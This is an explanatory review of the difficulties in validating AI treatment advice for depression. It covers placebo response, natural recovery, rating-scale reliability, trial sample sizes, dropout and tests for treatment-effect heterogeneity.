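# Evaluating AI Treatment Recommendations When Outcomes Are Slow, Noisy and Confounded

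## What it means to validate treatment advice

AI systems for treatment advice take a patient's history, symptoms and test results and propose a drug, a dose or a course of therapy. Most are decision-support systems, which advise a clinician who makes the final choice. Validating such a system means finding out whether patients do better when their clinicians have its advice than they would without it. Much of the research tests only whether experts like the advice or whether the software forecasts well, and both are easier standards to meet.

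*Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026) describes current prescribing for depression as "educated trial-and-error" in which only a third of patients reach remission on their first treatment. There is clearly room for better choices, but treatment advice is hard to validate because antidepressants take weeks to work, many patients improve on placebo, and symptom scores come from questionnaires and interviews, with no blood test to confirm them.

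A doctor starts a woman with fairly severe depression on escitalopram, a common antidepressant. A decision-support system would have chosen sertraline, another antidepressant. Over eight weeks, her score on a symptom questionnaire falls from 18 out of 27 to 11. She sleeps better but still struggles at work.

Her partial improvement is almost worthless as evidence for either the doctor's choice or the AI's, because nobody can observe how she would have scored if treated differently. On sertraline, she might have reached 4, reached the same 11, or stayed at 17. With no drug, her score might have fallen to 12.

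Data from more similar patients would identify the better drug only slowly, because the difference between two reasonable drugs is probably small. Kleinerman and colleagues built a prototype that displays the chance of remission and the risks of three side effects for each of five antidepressants. For an invented patient with moderate depression, it showed a 42% chance of remission on escitalopram and 46% on sertraline. The team based these figures on the literature and expert opinion, to study how doctors use such a display. If the figures were exactly right, a randomised trial would need roughly 2,400 patients on each drug to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

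### Scoring depression

The questionnaire in the example is the PHQ-9, which patients fill in themselves. It has nine questions, one for each symptom in the diagnostic criteria for major depression. Patients mark how often each symptom has been a problem over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, set the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression at total scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20.

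The usual measure in clinical trials has been the Hamilton scale, or HAM-D, which a trained rater scores after an interview. Kroenke and colleagues estimate that it takes a clinician 15 to 30 minutes and note that raters need substantial training to agree reasonably well with one another. The Montgomery–Åsberg scale, or MADRS, also needs a trained rater but is about half as long. Its designers wanted it to be more sensitive to the changes that treatment brings.

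Researchers usually reduce these scores to two yes-or-no outcomes. Response means the score has fallen by at least half since the start of treatment, and remission means it is below a fixed cutoff, low enough that few symptoms remain. *Real-World Effectiveness and Safety of Esketamine Nasal Spray in Treatment-Resistant Depression* defines remission as a PHQ-9 score under 5, and for response it requires a final score under 10 as well as the halving. By these definitions, the woman who went from 18 to 11 has neither responded nor remitted, even though her score fell by seven points and the same study treats five points as the smallest clinically important change.

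Studies use different cutoffs for remission from depression. Among those in the review *Economic evaluation of interventions for treatment-resistant depression*, remission usually meant a HAM-D score of 7 or less, but sometimes 8 or less, and the MADRS cutoff ranged from 10 to 12. *WISE-Therapy*, a psychotherapy trial, used a MADRS cutoff of 7. A patient with a final MADRS score of 9 would therefore be in remission in one study but not in another, and two systems may have different remission rates only because they were evaluated with different cutoffs.

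### Policies and their value

Statisticians describe the missing comparison using potential outcomes, the results a patient would have under each available treatment. For the woman above, Y(escitalopram) is 11. Y(sertraline) exists in principle, but it can never be observed because her doctor chose escitalopram. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard name for this difficulty, the fundamental problem of causal inference.

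Average outcomes are easier to estimate than individual ones, so it is more practical to judge a whole rule by its average outcome. A policy is a rule that assigns each patient a treatment based on the information available about that patient. "Sertraline for everyone" is a policy, and so is a neural network that selects a drug for each case. The way clinicians actually chose treatments in the recorded data is also a policy, called the behaviour policy. Two doctors may treat similar patients differently, so the behaviour policy gives each drug a probability, whereas a computer program might select just one.

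Policy value is the average outcome if every patient in a population got the treatment that the policy picks:

V(π) = E[Y(π(X))]

Here π is the policy, X is the information about a patient, π(X) is the treatment the policy picks for that patient, and E is the average over the population. If Y is 1 for remission and 0 otherwise, V is the share of patients who would remit under the policy.

The choice of Y can change which treatment a policy recommends. In Kleinerman and colleagues' figures for the same invented patient, mirtazapine has a 41% chance of remission and a 50% chance of weight gain, while bupropion has a 39% chance of remission and a 1.2% chance of weight gain. A policy that maximises remission alone would recommend mirtazapine, which many patients would not prefer.

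With these definitions, validating advice becomes a question about a difference:

V(care with the advice) − V(care without it)

The outcomes of care with AI advice depend on clinicians as well as the AI's own policy, because clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore a recommendation. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) calls the result a joint human–AI policy. Without the advice, the same clinicians would have given many patients the same prescription, so any gain has to come from patients whose treatment changes.

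Gutman and colleagues point out that a system need not be right about every patient to be worth having. It needs to beat current practice on average, and it can withhold advice where the evidence is thin. However, an average improvement can hide harm to a smaller group of patients.

### Forecasting, choosing and helping

People who promote these systems often conflate three claims: that the AI predicts who will recover, that it picks the better treatment, and that giving its advice to clinicians improves outcomes. A system can be good at forecasting and useless at choosing, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose there are two drugs and 200 depressed patients, half recently ill and half with long-standing illness.

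| Patients | Would remit on drug A | Would remit on drug B | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 recently ill | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| 100 long-standing | 20 | 30 | 25 |

Doctors have so far chosen between the drugs by coin toss. A model trained on their records, using length of illness but not the drug, predicts 55% and 25%. Both predictions are correct and will stay correct for new patients as long as doctors keep choosing this way.

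Now a clinic starts using the forecasts to choose prescriptions. Drug A is thought to be stronger, so the clinic saves it for patients with a poor outlook and gives B to everyone else. Remissions fall from 80 in 200 to 70, whereas the opposite rule would have produced 90. The clinic can't tell from the forecasts which rule is better, because they don't include how outcomes differ between the two drugs. A trial of A against B in all 200 patients wouldn't help either, since each drug on its own yields 80 remissions. The model still looks fine after remissions fall, because recently ill patients still recover more often than the others by the same 30 points.

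van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2022), in *From algorithms to action*, describe a case of the same shape in advanced lung cancer. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. A clinician concludes that they will not live long enough to benefit from palliative radiotherapy and withholds it. But fast-growing tumours are the ones more susceptible to radiotherapy, so these patients die sooner still, and a validation study run while the model is in use would again find it accurate.

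Depression researchers distinguish prognostic variables, which predict how well a patient will do on a given treatment, from prescriptive ones, which predict which of two treatments will suit the patient better. *Predicting Optimal Outcomes in Cognitive Therapy or Interpersonal Psychotherapy for Depressed Individuals* sets out the distinction. Only prescriptive variables can make matching patients to treatments improve outcomes. *The Personalized Advantage Index* gives examples of both kinds from a comparison of antidepressants with cognitive behavioural therapy. Older patients and those with chronic depression did worse on either treatment, so age and chronicity help with prognosis but not with choosing a treatment. Patients who also had a personality disorder did better on medication than in therapy, while those who were married or living with a partner did better in therapy.

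A good recommendation improves a patient's treatment only if it changes what the doctor prescribes. Suppose an AI has found the good rule in the table, which would produce a remission rate of 45%, compared with 40% for doctors who choose by coin toss. The doctors already agree with the AI half the time. If they revise one in three of the prescriptions it disagrees with, about 33 of the 200 patients change drugs, and each gains ten percentage points in the chance of remission. That makes about three extra remissions and a rate just under 42%. One in three is not too pessimistic a guess, since physicians who tried Kleinerman and colleagues' prototype changed their initial choice in 16% to 33% of cases, depending on how the prototype combined benefits and side effects.

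Advice can change decisions without improving them, and a clear example comes from the courts. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a Wisconsin trial that randomised whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation on cash bail. Seeing it raised the judge's agreement with the algorithm by about 5.6 percentage points but did not change the judge's error rate. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, so following it more closely would not have helped. The study evaluated the human alone, the human with AI and the AI alone separately, and studies of medical advice need to do the same.

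### The systems under test

Prediction models are the most familiar kind of AI system for depression. They estimate an outcome, typically the chance of remission on each drug, and the clinician decides how to act on it. The system in *Evaluating the Clinical Feasibility of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered, Web-Based Clinical Decision Support* combines a neural network that makes such predictions with the steps of a Canadian treatment guideline. Seven physicians tried it, and the main outcome was appointment length, which is reasonable to check early on but isn't evidence about recovery.

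Learned treatment policies recommend treatments directly. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2025) defines a dynamic treatment regime as a sequence of decision rules, one per decision point, that tailor treatment to the patient's changing state. The best regime is the one with the highest policy value. Q-learning, a common way to look for it, works backwards from the last decision. Analysts first model how the final outcome depends on the last treatment and everything before it, and pick the treatment with the best expected outcome. They then do the same for the previous decision, assuming that the patient will get the best option at every later decision.

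*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts how Schulte and colleagues derived a treatment rule in 2014 from STAR\*D, a large American depression trial that started 4,041 adults on the same drug and moved those who needed more treatment through further stages. Using complete records for 795 patients, they produced a short rule for when to switch treatment and when to add to it. At the first decision, patients switch if the slope of their symptom score is above −1.09, meaning that symptoms are falling slowly or not at all, and at the next decision everybody switches. The rule is easy to follow, but that doesn't show whether following it helps patients.

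Language models are the newest advisers and the hardest to define as policies, because their advice may depend on how the question is worded. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) presented 19 written cases to 41 models, each case in the voice of a clinician, a caregiver and the patient, and collected 35,055 free-text answers. If a model recommends therapy to the caregiver and a drug to the clinician for the same case, it has at least two policies, each with its own value. Hardly any studies have measured these values. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) reviewed 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models and found 16 reusable treatment benchmarks that involved real patient outcomes.

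### Slow, noisy and confounded

Advice on hospital insulin dosing can be much easier to validate, because a sensor measures glucose around the clock, doses change daily, and guidelines set a target for the share of time a patient's glucose should spend in a healthy range. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a randomised trial in which Ying and colleagues needed only five days to compare an AI's dosing advice with that of senior endocrinologists. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in range with the AI and 73.6% with the specialists, so the AI met the trial's preset standard for being no worse.

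Depression responds to treatment slowly by comparison. *Genome-wide association study of antidepressant response* used week 12 of STAR\*D as its endpoint because most of the patients who responded or remitted did so at or after week 8. *Exploring the Effect of Genetic Testing on Personalised Treatment Plans for Depression* judged remission earlier, at six weeks. Delay does most harm to randomised trials, which become long and expensive and lose patients, and to monitoring after release, where a faulty update can guide prescriptions for months before the bad results come in. It also makes proxy outcomes attractive, such as a symptom score at week two.

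Outcomes are noisy when they vary for reasons unrelated to the choice of treatment, such as placebo response or disagreement between raters. Noise limits the accuracy of any outcome prediction. A randomised comparison stays fair despite noise but needs many more patients. Noise affects estimates from past records more, because often only a fraction of the recorded patients got the treatment that the new policy would have picked.

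Confounding means that the reasons for choosing a treatment also affect the outcome. If doctors save one drug for their sickest patients, its results can look poor even if it works well. This is the central weakness of estimating treatment effects from past records. Gutman and colleagues stress that bias from an unrecorded cause persists however large the sample, and that no test on the data can rule such a cause out. Randomisation removes this problem, which justifies the expense of trials.

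Comparing the AI with experts removes the need to wait for an outcome and measure it, but it relies on judgment the experts formed by treating the same kinds of patients. Kaul and Khurshid observe that clinicians never see how a patient would have fared on the other treatment. A psychiatrist with thirty years in practice has therefore seen thousands of results like the fall from 18 to 11 without the comparison needed to interpret them.

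## How placebo response, natural recovery and rating error obscure results

The woman whose PHQ-9 score fell from 18 to 11 took a drug for eight weeks, but other things could have lowered her score over the same period. Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, treat an observed change as the sum of several effects. With staff attention and measurement error as separate terms, the sum is:

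observed change = natural recovery + regression to the mean + expectation + attention + drug effect + measurement error

A patient's record contains only the total change in her symptom score, which combines the drug's effect with placebo response, natural recovery and rating error. Treating these as a simple sum is itself a simplification, since a drug can add little for a patient who would have improved greatly on placebo.

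### Where a change in score comes from

Depressive episodes often end without treatment. *Statistical Issues in TBI Clinical Studies* cites a meta-analysis by Posternak and Miller in which untreated patients' symptoms fell by 10–15% over 2 to 20 weeks and about 20% of patients remitted. A later study by Posternak's group put the median length of an untreated episode at roughly 23 weeks or more. If episodes end at a constant rate, up to 21% of ongoing episodes will end in any eight-week period. Antidepressants work slowly enough for this to matter. In the first stage of STAR\*D, about a third of the patients who eventually responded did so only after week six.

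Regression to the mean needs no recovery at all. Symptoms fluctuate, and *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* notes that patients typically seek care when theirs are worse than usual, so the next measurement will probably be closer to average. The expected second score is

μ + r(x − μ)

where x is the first score, μ is the average in the group the patient comes from, and r is the correlation between scores on two occasions. Suppose a clinic's patients average 18 on the HAM-D and one of them scores 24. If r is 0.8, her expected next score is 22.8. If r is 0.65, it is 21.9, a fall of about two points, which is as much as the average antidepressant achieves over placebo.

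Raters can also create false improvement. Trials usually set a minimum severity score for entry, and Berendsen, Verdegaal and colleagues (2020), in *An old but still burning problem*, warn that raters may inflate baseline scores to enrol patients quickly. If the minimum is 20 and a rater records an 18 as a 20, an accurate later rating will show two points of improvement in a patient who hasn't changed.

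Expectation, the patient's belief that treatment will help, can change both how she feels and how she describes her feelings. Attention includes regular appointments, long interviews and a nurse's calls about side effects. Measurement error occurs when the same degree of illness gets different scores, perhaps because two raters interpret an answer differently.

Comparing randomised groups removes whatever the groups have in common, so the choice of control matters.

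| Part of the change | Untreated control group | Placebo control group | Usual care, compared with openly given AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural recovery | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Regression to the mean | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Expectation | Remains | Removed if blinding holds | Remains |
| Attention | Remains | Removed | Removed only if contact is equal |
| Random measurement error | Adds noise | Adds noise | Adds noise |

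A before-and-after study with no control group does not remove the effects of placebo response, natural recovery or rating error, so a clinic that installs an AI system and reports that its patients improved by nine points has shown almost nothing about whether the system helped.

### The size of the placebo response

In the large collection of antidepressant trials that Volkmann and colleagues used, patients on placebo improved by an average of 8.8 HAM-D points, with a standard deviation of 7.7, and the drugs added about 2 points. The placebo response therefore makes up about four-fifths of the improvement on a drug. The two-point difference is also small by clinical standards. Volkmann and colleagues cite research in which changes of up to three points corresponded to "no change" in a clinician's overall impression. However, the average could conceal larger benefits for some patients.

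*Guidelines for the pharmacological acute treatment of major depression* gives response rates of about 50% on antidepressants and 40% on placebo when each patient is counted as either a responder or a non-responder. It criticises a German guideline for relying on two outdated studies to put the placebo rate at 25–35%. Researchers disagree about whether the rate has risen. The same paper cites a meta-analysis that found no increase since 1991, whereas *Current progress in targeted pharmacotherapy to treat symptoms of major depressive disorder* refers to some evidence of an increase over 30 years. Because the placebo rate may have risen, comparing an AI system's patients with the control group of an old trial is unsafe.

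Patients whose earlier treatments failed also improve on placebo. *Placebo response in treatment resistant depression* pooled 46 studies and found a large average improvement of 1.08 standard deviations.

It is uncertain how much of the improvement in a placebo group comes from expectation. In *Placebo Effect in the Treatment of Depression and Anxiety*, Kirsch distinguishes the placebo response (everything that happens in the placebo group) from the placebo effect (the part the placebo causes). Measuring the effect requires a third group that receives no treatment, and *The role of the communicated treatment rationale on treatment outcome* notes that few antidepressant placebo studies include one. Kirsch and Guy Sapirstein instead used untreated groups from psychotherapy studies, and attributed 25% of the improvement on antidepressants to natural change, 50% to the placebo effect and 25%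 to the drug.

Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, used trials that had randomised patients to no treatment, placebo or active treatment. In depression, patients improved by 0.44 standard deviations with no treatment, 0.54 with placebo and 1.27 with active treatment, so natural change made up 35% of the improvement with active treatment, placebo effect 8% and the treatment itself 57%. Neither split deserves much confidence. Kirsch and Sapirstein compared patients from different studies, while Krogsbøll and colleagues had just three depression trials with about 45 patients in each group, and two of those trials tested acupuncture and bright light. A drug trial with a working placebo control does not need the split, because comparing the groups removes both natural change and placebo effect. If one group in a trial of AI advice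 knows about the advice, the comparison removes only natural change, so the split is needed.

### Expectation when an AI makes the choice

An AI recommendation could help patients just because they believe the drug was matched to them. *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect* (Sandra, Olson and colleagues, 2023) tested this with pain. The experimenters told 85 healthy young adults that a machine with dials and flashing lights would reduce the pain of heat on the forearm. Everyone gave saliva for a supposed genetic test and had a sham skin test. One group heard that the machine was being adjusted to their results, and the other heard that the tests had only checked their eligibility. Both explanations were about 300 words long, so the groups received similar attention.

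The machine did nothing, but the experimenters first made it seem effective by secretly lowering the heat whenever the machine was on. They then kept the heat constant and compared pain ratings with the machine on and off. Pain intensity fell by 11% in the group that believed the machine was personalised and by 3% in the other group. Brief heat pain in students is very different from eight weeks of depression, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to depression treatment. But AI advice for depression shares these features with the experiment: the patient answers many questions, a computer processes them, and a doctor presents the result as chosen for her.

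Software can also produce a placebo response. Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2026), in *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms*, reviewed 30 trials of mental health software in which control participants used a version with the active component removed or reduced. These participants' PHQ-9 scores improved by 0.44 standard deviations. That figure includes natural recovery and regression to the mean as well as any effect of expectation, and more than half the trials enrolled people who weren't patients. Because patients rate themselves on the PHQ-9, the rating isn't blinded if they know about the AI.

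Clinicians' expectations can also affect results. A doctor who trusts the system may present the recommended drug more confidently or wait longer before stopping it, and may rate the patient's improvement more generously.

*Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* raises the question of whether expectancy is a nuisance or a mechanism. For AI advice it can be both. If hope relieves depression, the relief is a real benefit and counts toward the value of care that includes the advice. However, a program that picked drugs at random could produce the same hope if it had an impressive interface. To attribute a benefit to the choice of drug, researchers need both groups to believe the same things about how their drugs were chosen.

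Drug trials have a related problem called functional unblinding, in which patients or staff work out the treatment from its effects. The problem is extreme with psychedelics because their effects are hard to mistake. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* explains that unblinding can raise hopes in the treated group, disappoint the control group and affect how therapists and raters behave. *Psychedelic Therapy vs Antidepressants for the Treatment of Depression* (2026) tried to account for this by comparing psychedelic trials with trials in which patients knew they were taking an ordinary antidepressant. According to UCSF's *Are psychedelics better antidepressants?* (2026), patients improved by about 12 points in both, and the apparent advantage of psychedelics disappeared.

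According to National Elf Service's *In the Land of the Unblind*, ordinary antidepressants did only marginally better in open trials than in blinded ones. If knowing the treatment adds so little to their results, disappointment among control patients may account for much of the psychedelics' earlier lead. This inference compares separate trials with different patients, but control patients in trials of AI advice could plausibly be disappointed too if they know that others are getting help from a computer.

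Blinding seems to hold fairly well in trials of modern antidepressants. *Assessment of blinding in randomized controlled trials of antidepressants for depressive disorders* (Lin et al., 2022) measured how well patients could guess which treatment they were getting, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.21, equivalent to about 60% correct guesses if half the patients take the drug and half guess that they do. It found no clear link between successful guessing and the apparent drug effect, but with usable data from only nine trials, it could easily have missed a link.

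### How reliable the scales are

A reliability coefficient is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between patients, so 1 means no measurement error. *Reliability of the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression* (2011) pooled studies published from 1960 to 2008 and found an average agreement between raters of 0.94. Retest reliability, which compares scores from two occasions, ranged from 0.65 to 0.98 and was generally lower when more time passed between them. Some of that decline must reflect real change in the patients. For the PHQ-9, *Charting the course of depression care* gives a retest reliability of 0.82 across eight studies.

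These coefficients sound reassuring until one converts them into points. The typical error in a single score is

SD × √(1 − reliability)

With a standard deviation of 8 HAM-D points, the error is 2.0 points at a reliability of 0.94 and 3.6 points at 0.80. A change score combines the errors of two ratings, so its error is 2.8 points at the higher reliability and 5.1 at the lower. On the PHQ-9, a retest reliability of 0.82 and an assumed standard deviation of 5 imply that 95% of patients whose condition hasn't changed would score within about six points of their first result. The woman's seven-point fall is therefore probably a real improvement, though we can't tell from the scores what caused it.

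Raters in ordinary trials may also agree less than the pooled HAM-D figure suggests, since researchers who publish reliability figures are probably those who took more care to make their ratings reliable. Of the 179 double-blind antidepressant trials that Berendsen and colleagues examined, 4.5% reported a coefficient for agreement between raters and 27.9% described any rater training. Sapko, Kolesar and colleagues (2024) report in *Quality Assurance of Depression Ratings in Psychiatric Clinical Trials* that the companies that run trials have generally accepted a six-point gap between a local rater and a central expert as agreement, which is three times the average drug effect.

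The total score on a depression scale can be reliable and still be hard to interpret. *The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale* finds that the total score is mostly reliable but many individual items are weak, and argues that the total mixes several dimensions of illness. A two-point improvement may come from better sleep in one patient and better mood in another.

### How many patients a comparison needs

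The standard calculation for comparing average scores in two equal groups is

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020), in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, simulated a typical trial in which patients start at 25 on the HAM-D and finish at 12.5 on sertraline or 14.5 on placebo, with a standard deviation of 8. Detecting that two-point difference takes

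2 × 7.84 × 64 / 4 ≈ 250 patients per group.

The two groups' final scores overlap heavily. If they follow a bell curve, a random patient on sertraline would finish better than a random patient on placebo only 57% of the time.

Two active drugs probably differ less in effect than a drug and a placebo do. The sample needed to detect a one-point difference rises to about 1,000 patients per group, because halving the standardized effect size quadruples the required sample. Trials of treatment advice often have to detect even smaller differences, since many patients would have received the same drug without the advice.

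Reducing scores to response or no response makes a treatment difference even harder to detect. A two-point difference with a standard deviation of 8 corresponds roughly to response rates of 50% and 40%. Detecting a difference between those rates takes about 385 patients per group, 135 more than comparing the scores themselves. The extra patients are needed because counting a 49% improvement as failure and a 51% improvement as success discards information.

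### Attempts to reduce the noise

Better measurement lowers the SD in the formula. For a fixed amount of real variation between patients, the required sample is proportional to 1/reliability, so raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts it by 37.5%, which Berendsen and colleagues round to 40%. The gain shrinks once ratings are reasonably good, because most of the remaining spread comes from real differences in how much patients recover. If the SD of 8 comes from a scale with a reliability of 0.8, perfect measurement would reduce the required sample only from 250 patients per group to about 200, and averaging two independent ratings would reduce it to about 225.

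Blinded central raters may be more useful for reducing bias than for improving precision. They interview patients remotely, don't know which treatment each patient received and have no stake in recruitment, so they have little reason to inflate a baseline score. Berendsen and colleagues consider them the best option and cite evidence that they lower the placebo response. In a trial of AI advice, central raters could also prevent the clinician's enthusiasm from influencing the ratings, although the patient's enthusiasm could still do so.

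New training tools may help raters score more consistently. In *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment*, expert raters scored simulated patients on the MADRS, and their agreement on the total score was 0.90. The study used so few simulated patients that the plausible range was 0.68 to 0.99, and agreement on simulated patients doesn't establish that training with them will improve ratings in a trial.

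*Current progress in targeted pharmacotherapy* credits using fewer sites, enrolling more severely ill patients and guarding against expectancy with helping to curb the growth of placebo response. But a trial that enrolls only severe cases is less useful for evaluating a system that will mostly advise on milder ones.

In a placebo run-in, everyone takes a placebo for a week or two, then investigators exclude those who improved and randomise the rest. Krogsbøll and colleagues found three blood pressure trials with run-ins of four to eight weeks. Regression to the mean had finished before randomisation, and later changes were very small. Run-ins work less well in depression trials, because a short run-in catches only the early improvers and natural recovery continues for months.

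Sequential parallel comparison tests the drug again in patients who did not respond to placebo. Suppose 100 patients start on a drug and 200 on placebo. If 40% of the placebo group respond, investigators randomise the 120 non-responders again, half to the drug and half to more placebo, and then combine the results of both stages. The second stage should have a lower placebo response, but it measures the drug's effect only in placebo non-responders and makes the trial longer. The reasoning behind both designs is stronger than the evidence that they make antidepressant trials more sensitive. Both also need a placebo phase, which a comparison of advised and unadvised care would not normally have.

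### Patients who leave early

About three in ten participants in antidepressant trials leave before the end. Some leave because they feel no better, some because they have recovered and see no reason to return, and others because of side effects. Statisticians call dropout informative when it depends on the outcome. Dropout for reasons unrelated to participants' depression would only make the trial's results less precise.

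Analysing only the patients who finish a trial can create a difference between two equally effective drugs, even when their dropout rates are the same. Suppose each drug has 100 patients, of whom 50 would respond if everyone stayed. On drug A, 30 non-responders lose patience and leave, so 50 of the 70 who finish have responded (71%). On drug B, 30 patients leave because of early nausea, which affects future responders and non-responders equally, so 35 of the 70 who finish have responded (50%).

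Multiple imputation tries to recover the missing scores. A statistical model learns from the recorded data how final scores relate to treatment, baseline severity and earlier ratings. The analyst uses it to fill in each missing score several times, with random variation, and so produces several complete datasets. The final estimate is the average across them. Its variance is

W + (1 + 1/m) × B

where m is the number of datasets, W is the average variance within them and B is the variance between their estimates. The B term keeps the analysis from treating guesses as observations.

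The method assumes that scores are missing at random, which here means that once the analysis accounts for the recorded data, whether a score is missing doesn't depend on the score itself. Suppose two women on the same drug both score 14 at week four, and the rest of their recorded data is the same. One stays in the study and finishes at 10, while the other gets worse in week five and drops out. The model will estimate the second woman's final score as near 10, because nothing in its data distinguishes her from the first.

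No test on the recorded data can rule out that patients with missing scores did worse than their imputed scores, so careful analysts make the imputed scores worse by a few points and check whether the conclusion still holds. If 30% of the patients on one drug have missing scores and their true scores are three points worse than the imputed ones, that drug's average worsens by 0.9 points. That would almost eliminate a one-point advantage over another antidepressant, even in a trial with 1,000 patients per group.

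## How much better matching can gain, and whether models achieve it

Matching patients to drugs can improve outcomes only if there is treatment-effect heterogeneity, meaning real differences between patients in how much a treatment helps them. On average, antidepressants lower HAM-D scores by about two points more than placebo does. If every patient gains two points on every drug, matching is pointless, however much data an AI system has. But the average would also be two if one patient in five gained ten points and the rest gained nothing, and a system that could identify that fifth would then be very useful.

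Patients on the same drug can do very differently even if the drug doesn't suit some of them better than others. Munkholm and colleagues showed this with simulated patients. In one of their scenarios, the patients with the best results on the drug benefited from it least. Suppose two patients start sertraline with a symptom score of 25. One finishes at 8 and counts as a responder, but would also have finished at 8 on placebo, so the drug made no difference. The other finishes at 18 and counts as a non-responder, but would have finished at 24 on placebo, so the drug lowered the score by six points.

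### The variance-ratio test

An ordinary trial can't reveal the drug's effect on one patient, but heterogeneity may still leave a trace in the spread of the scores. A patient's improvement on the drug equals the improvement she would have had on placebo plus the drug's effect on her, and if that effect varies between patients, it will usually spread the results out. For a whole trial:

Var(drug arm) = Var(placebo arm) + t² + 2r(SD)(t)

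Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. SD is the standard deviation in the placebo arm, t is the standard deviation of the individual effects, and r is the correlation between a patient's effect and improvement on placebo. Volkmann (2020) derives the formula in *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio*. It relies on randomisation, which makes the placebo patients a fair guide to how the drug patients would have done without the drug. If the drug helps everyone equally, t is 0 and both arms have the same standard deviation, so the variability ratio (the drug arm's standard deviation divided by the placebo arm's) is 1.

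Several groups have applied this test to the same public collection of 522 antidepressant trials. Plöderl and Hengartner's *What are the chances for personalised treatment with antidepressants?* (2019) found no extra variability on the drugs. Volkmann and colleagues and Munkholm and colleagues got the same result. So did the corrected version of *Individual Differences in Response to Antidepressants* (Maslej, Mulsant and colleagues, 2021), which added 15 newer trials to the collection before selecting the usable ones.

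| Study | Trials | Patients | Variability ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkmann and colleagues | 169 | 58,687 | 1.01 (1.00–1.02) |
| Munkholm and colleagues | 222 | 61,144 | 1.00 (0.99–1.02) for change in score, 0.98 (0.96–1.00) for final score |
| Maslej and colleagues, corrected | 91 | 18,965 | 1.02 (0.99–1.05) |

Maslej's team had first reported the opposite in *Individual Differences in Response to Antidepressants*, which covered 87 trials and found 14% more variability on antidepressants than on placebo. That result seemed to support personalised prescribing, but JAMA Psychiatry retracted the paper in June 2020, according to Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatric drugs.

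The original analysis used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. This is a fair adjustment only if the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean. Patients on antidepressants finish with lower scores, so dividing by the mean makes their results look more variable than they are. In the sertraline trial that Munkholm and colleagues simulated, both arms have a standard deviation of 8, but the coefficient is 8/12.5 = 0.64 on the drug and 8/14.5 = 0.55 on placebo, a spurious excess of 16%. In Volkmann and colleagues' own data, a 1% rise in the mean went with a rise of only about 0.1% in the standard deviation. The corrected paper estimates this relationship from the trials instead of assuming that the two are proportional.

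The agreement between these studies is less impressive than it looks. The corrected paper was the fifth meta-analysis of the same source trials, as Ronald Kessler and Alex Luedtke point out in an editorial quoted by the medical news site Physician's Weekly.

### What a ratio near 1 can hide

The test is also insensitive. If SD is 8, t is 2 and r is 0, the variance in the drug arm is 64 + 4 = 68, so its standard deviation is 8.25 and the ratio is only 1.03. Yet with a t of 2, the effects vary substantially when their average is also 2. If they follow a bell curve, about one patient in six gains more than four points, and another one in six does no better on the drug than on placebo. The interval from Maslej and colleagues includes 1.03, while those from Volkmann and Munkholm narrowly exclude it. With r at 0, an upper limit of 1.02 allows a t of up to 1.6 points, and a limit of 1.05 allows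 up to 2.6.

A negative r can hide a much larger t. If the patients who would do well on placebo gain least from the drug, the last term in the formula offsets t², and the ratio is exactly 1 whenever t = −2r(SD). With an SD of 8, a correlation of −0.125 hides a t of 2, and a correlation of −0.5 hides a t of 8. If r were −1, t could be 16, or twice the SD, which is why Maslej and colleagues describe their result as consistent with a spread of up to 16.1 points. Nobody can measure r directly, because that would require observing the same patient's outcome both on the drug and on placebo.

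Volkmann and colleagues think large differences between patients are unlikely because they would require a strong correlation. A spread of 6.5 points, which counted as large in their simulations, fits a ratio of 1 only if the correlation is about −0.42. Munkholm and colleagues go further and suggest assuming that the average effect applies to each patient. But some negative correlation is plausible, because a patient who would recover fully on placebo has no symptoms left for a drug to relieve. Such differences could help a doctor decide who needs an antidepressant at all, but not choose between two antidepressants, since that patient gains nothing from either.

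Comparing whole distributions gives more detail than comparing their spread. Meyerson, Pieper and Hoyle (2023), in *Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response*, pooled data on 57,313 severely depressed patients from trials that companies had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. They ranked patients in each arm by percentage improvement and compared the arms at the same percentile. At the 55th percentile, patients improved by 52.0% on drugs and 38.5% on placebo, a gap of 13.5 percentage points. At the 95th percentile, the gap was only 2.8 points.

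If each patient would rank the same in either arm, these gaps mean that antidepressants help nearly everyone a little. Without that assumption, the data also fit a larger benefit for fewer patients. Stone and colleagues, who first analysed these trials, inferred that 15% of participants have a strong response specific to the drug. Meyerson and colleagues suspect that the subgroups behind that figure are a statistical artefact.

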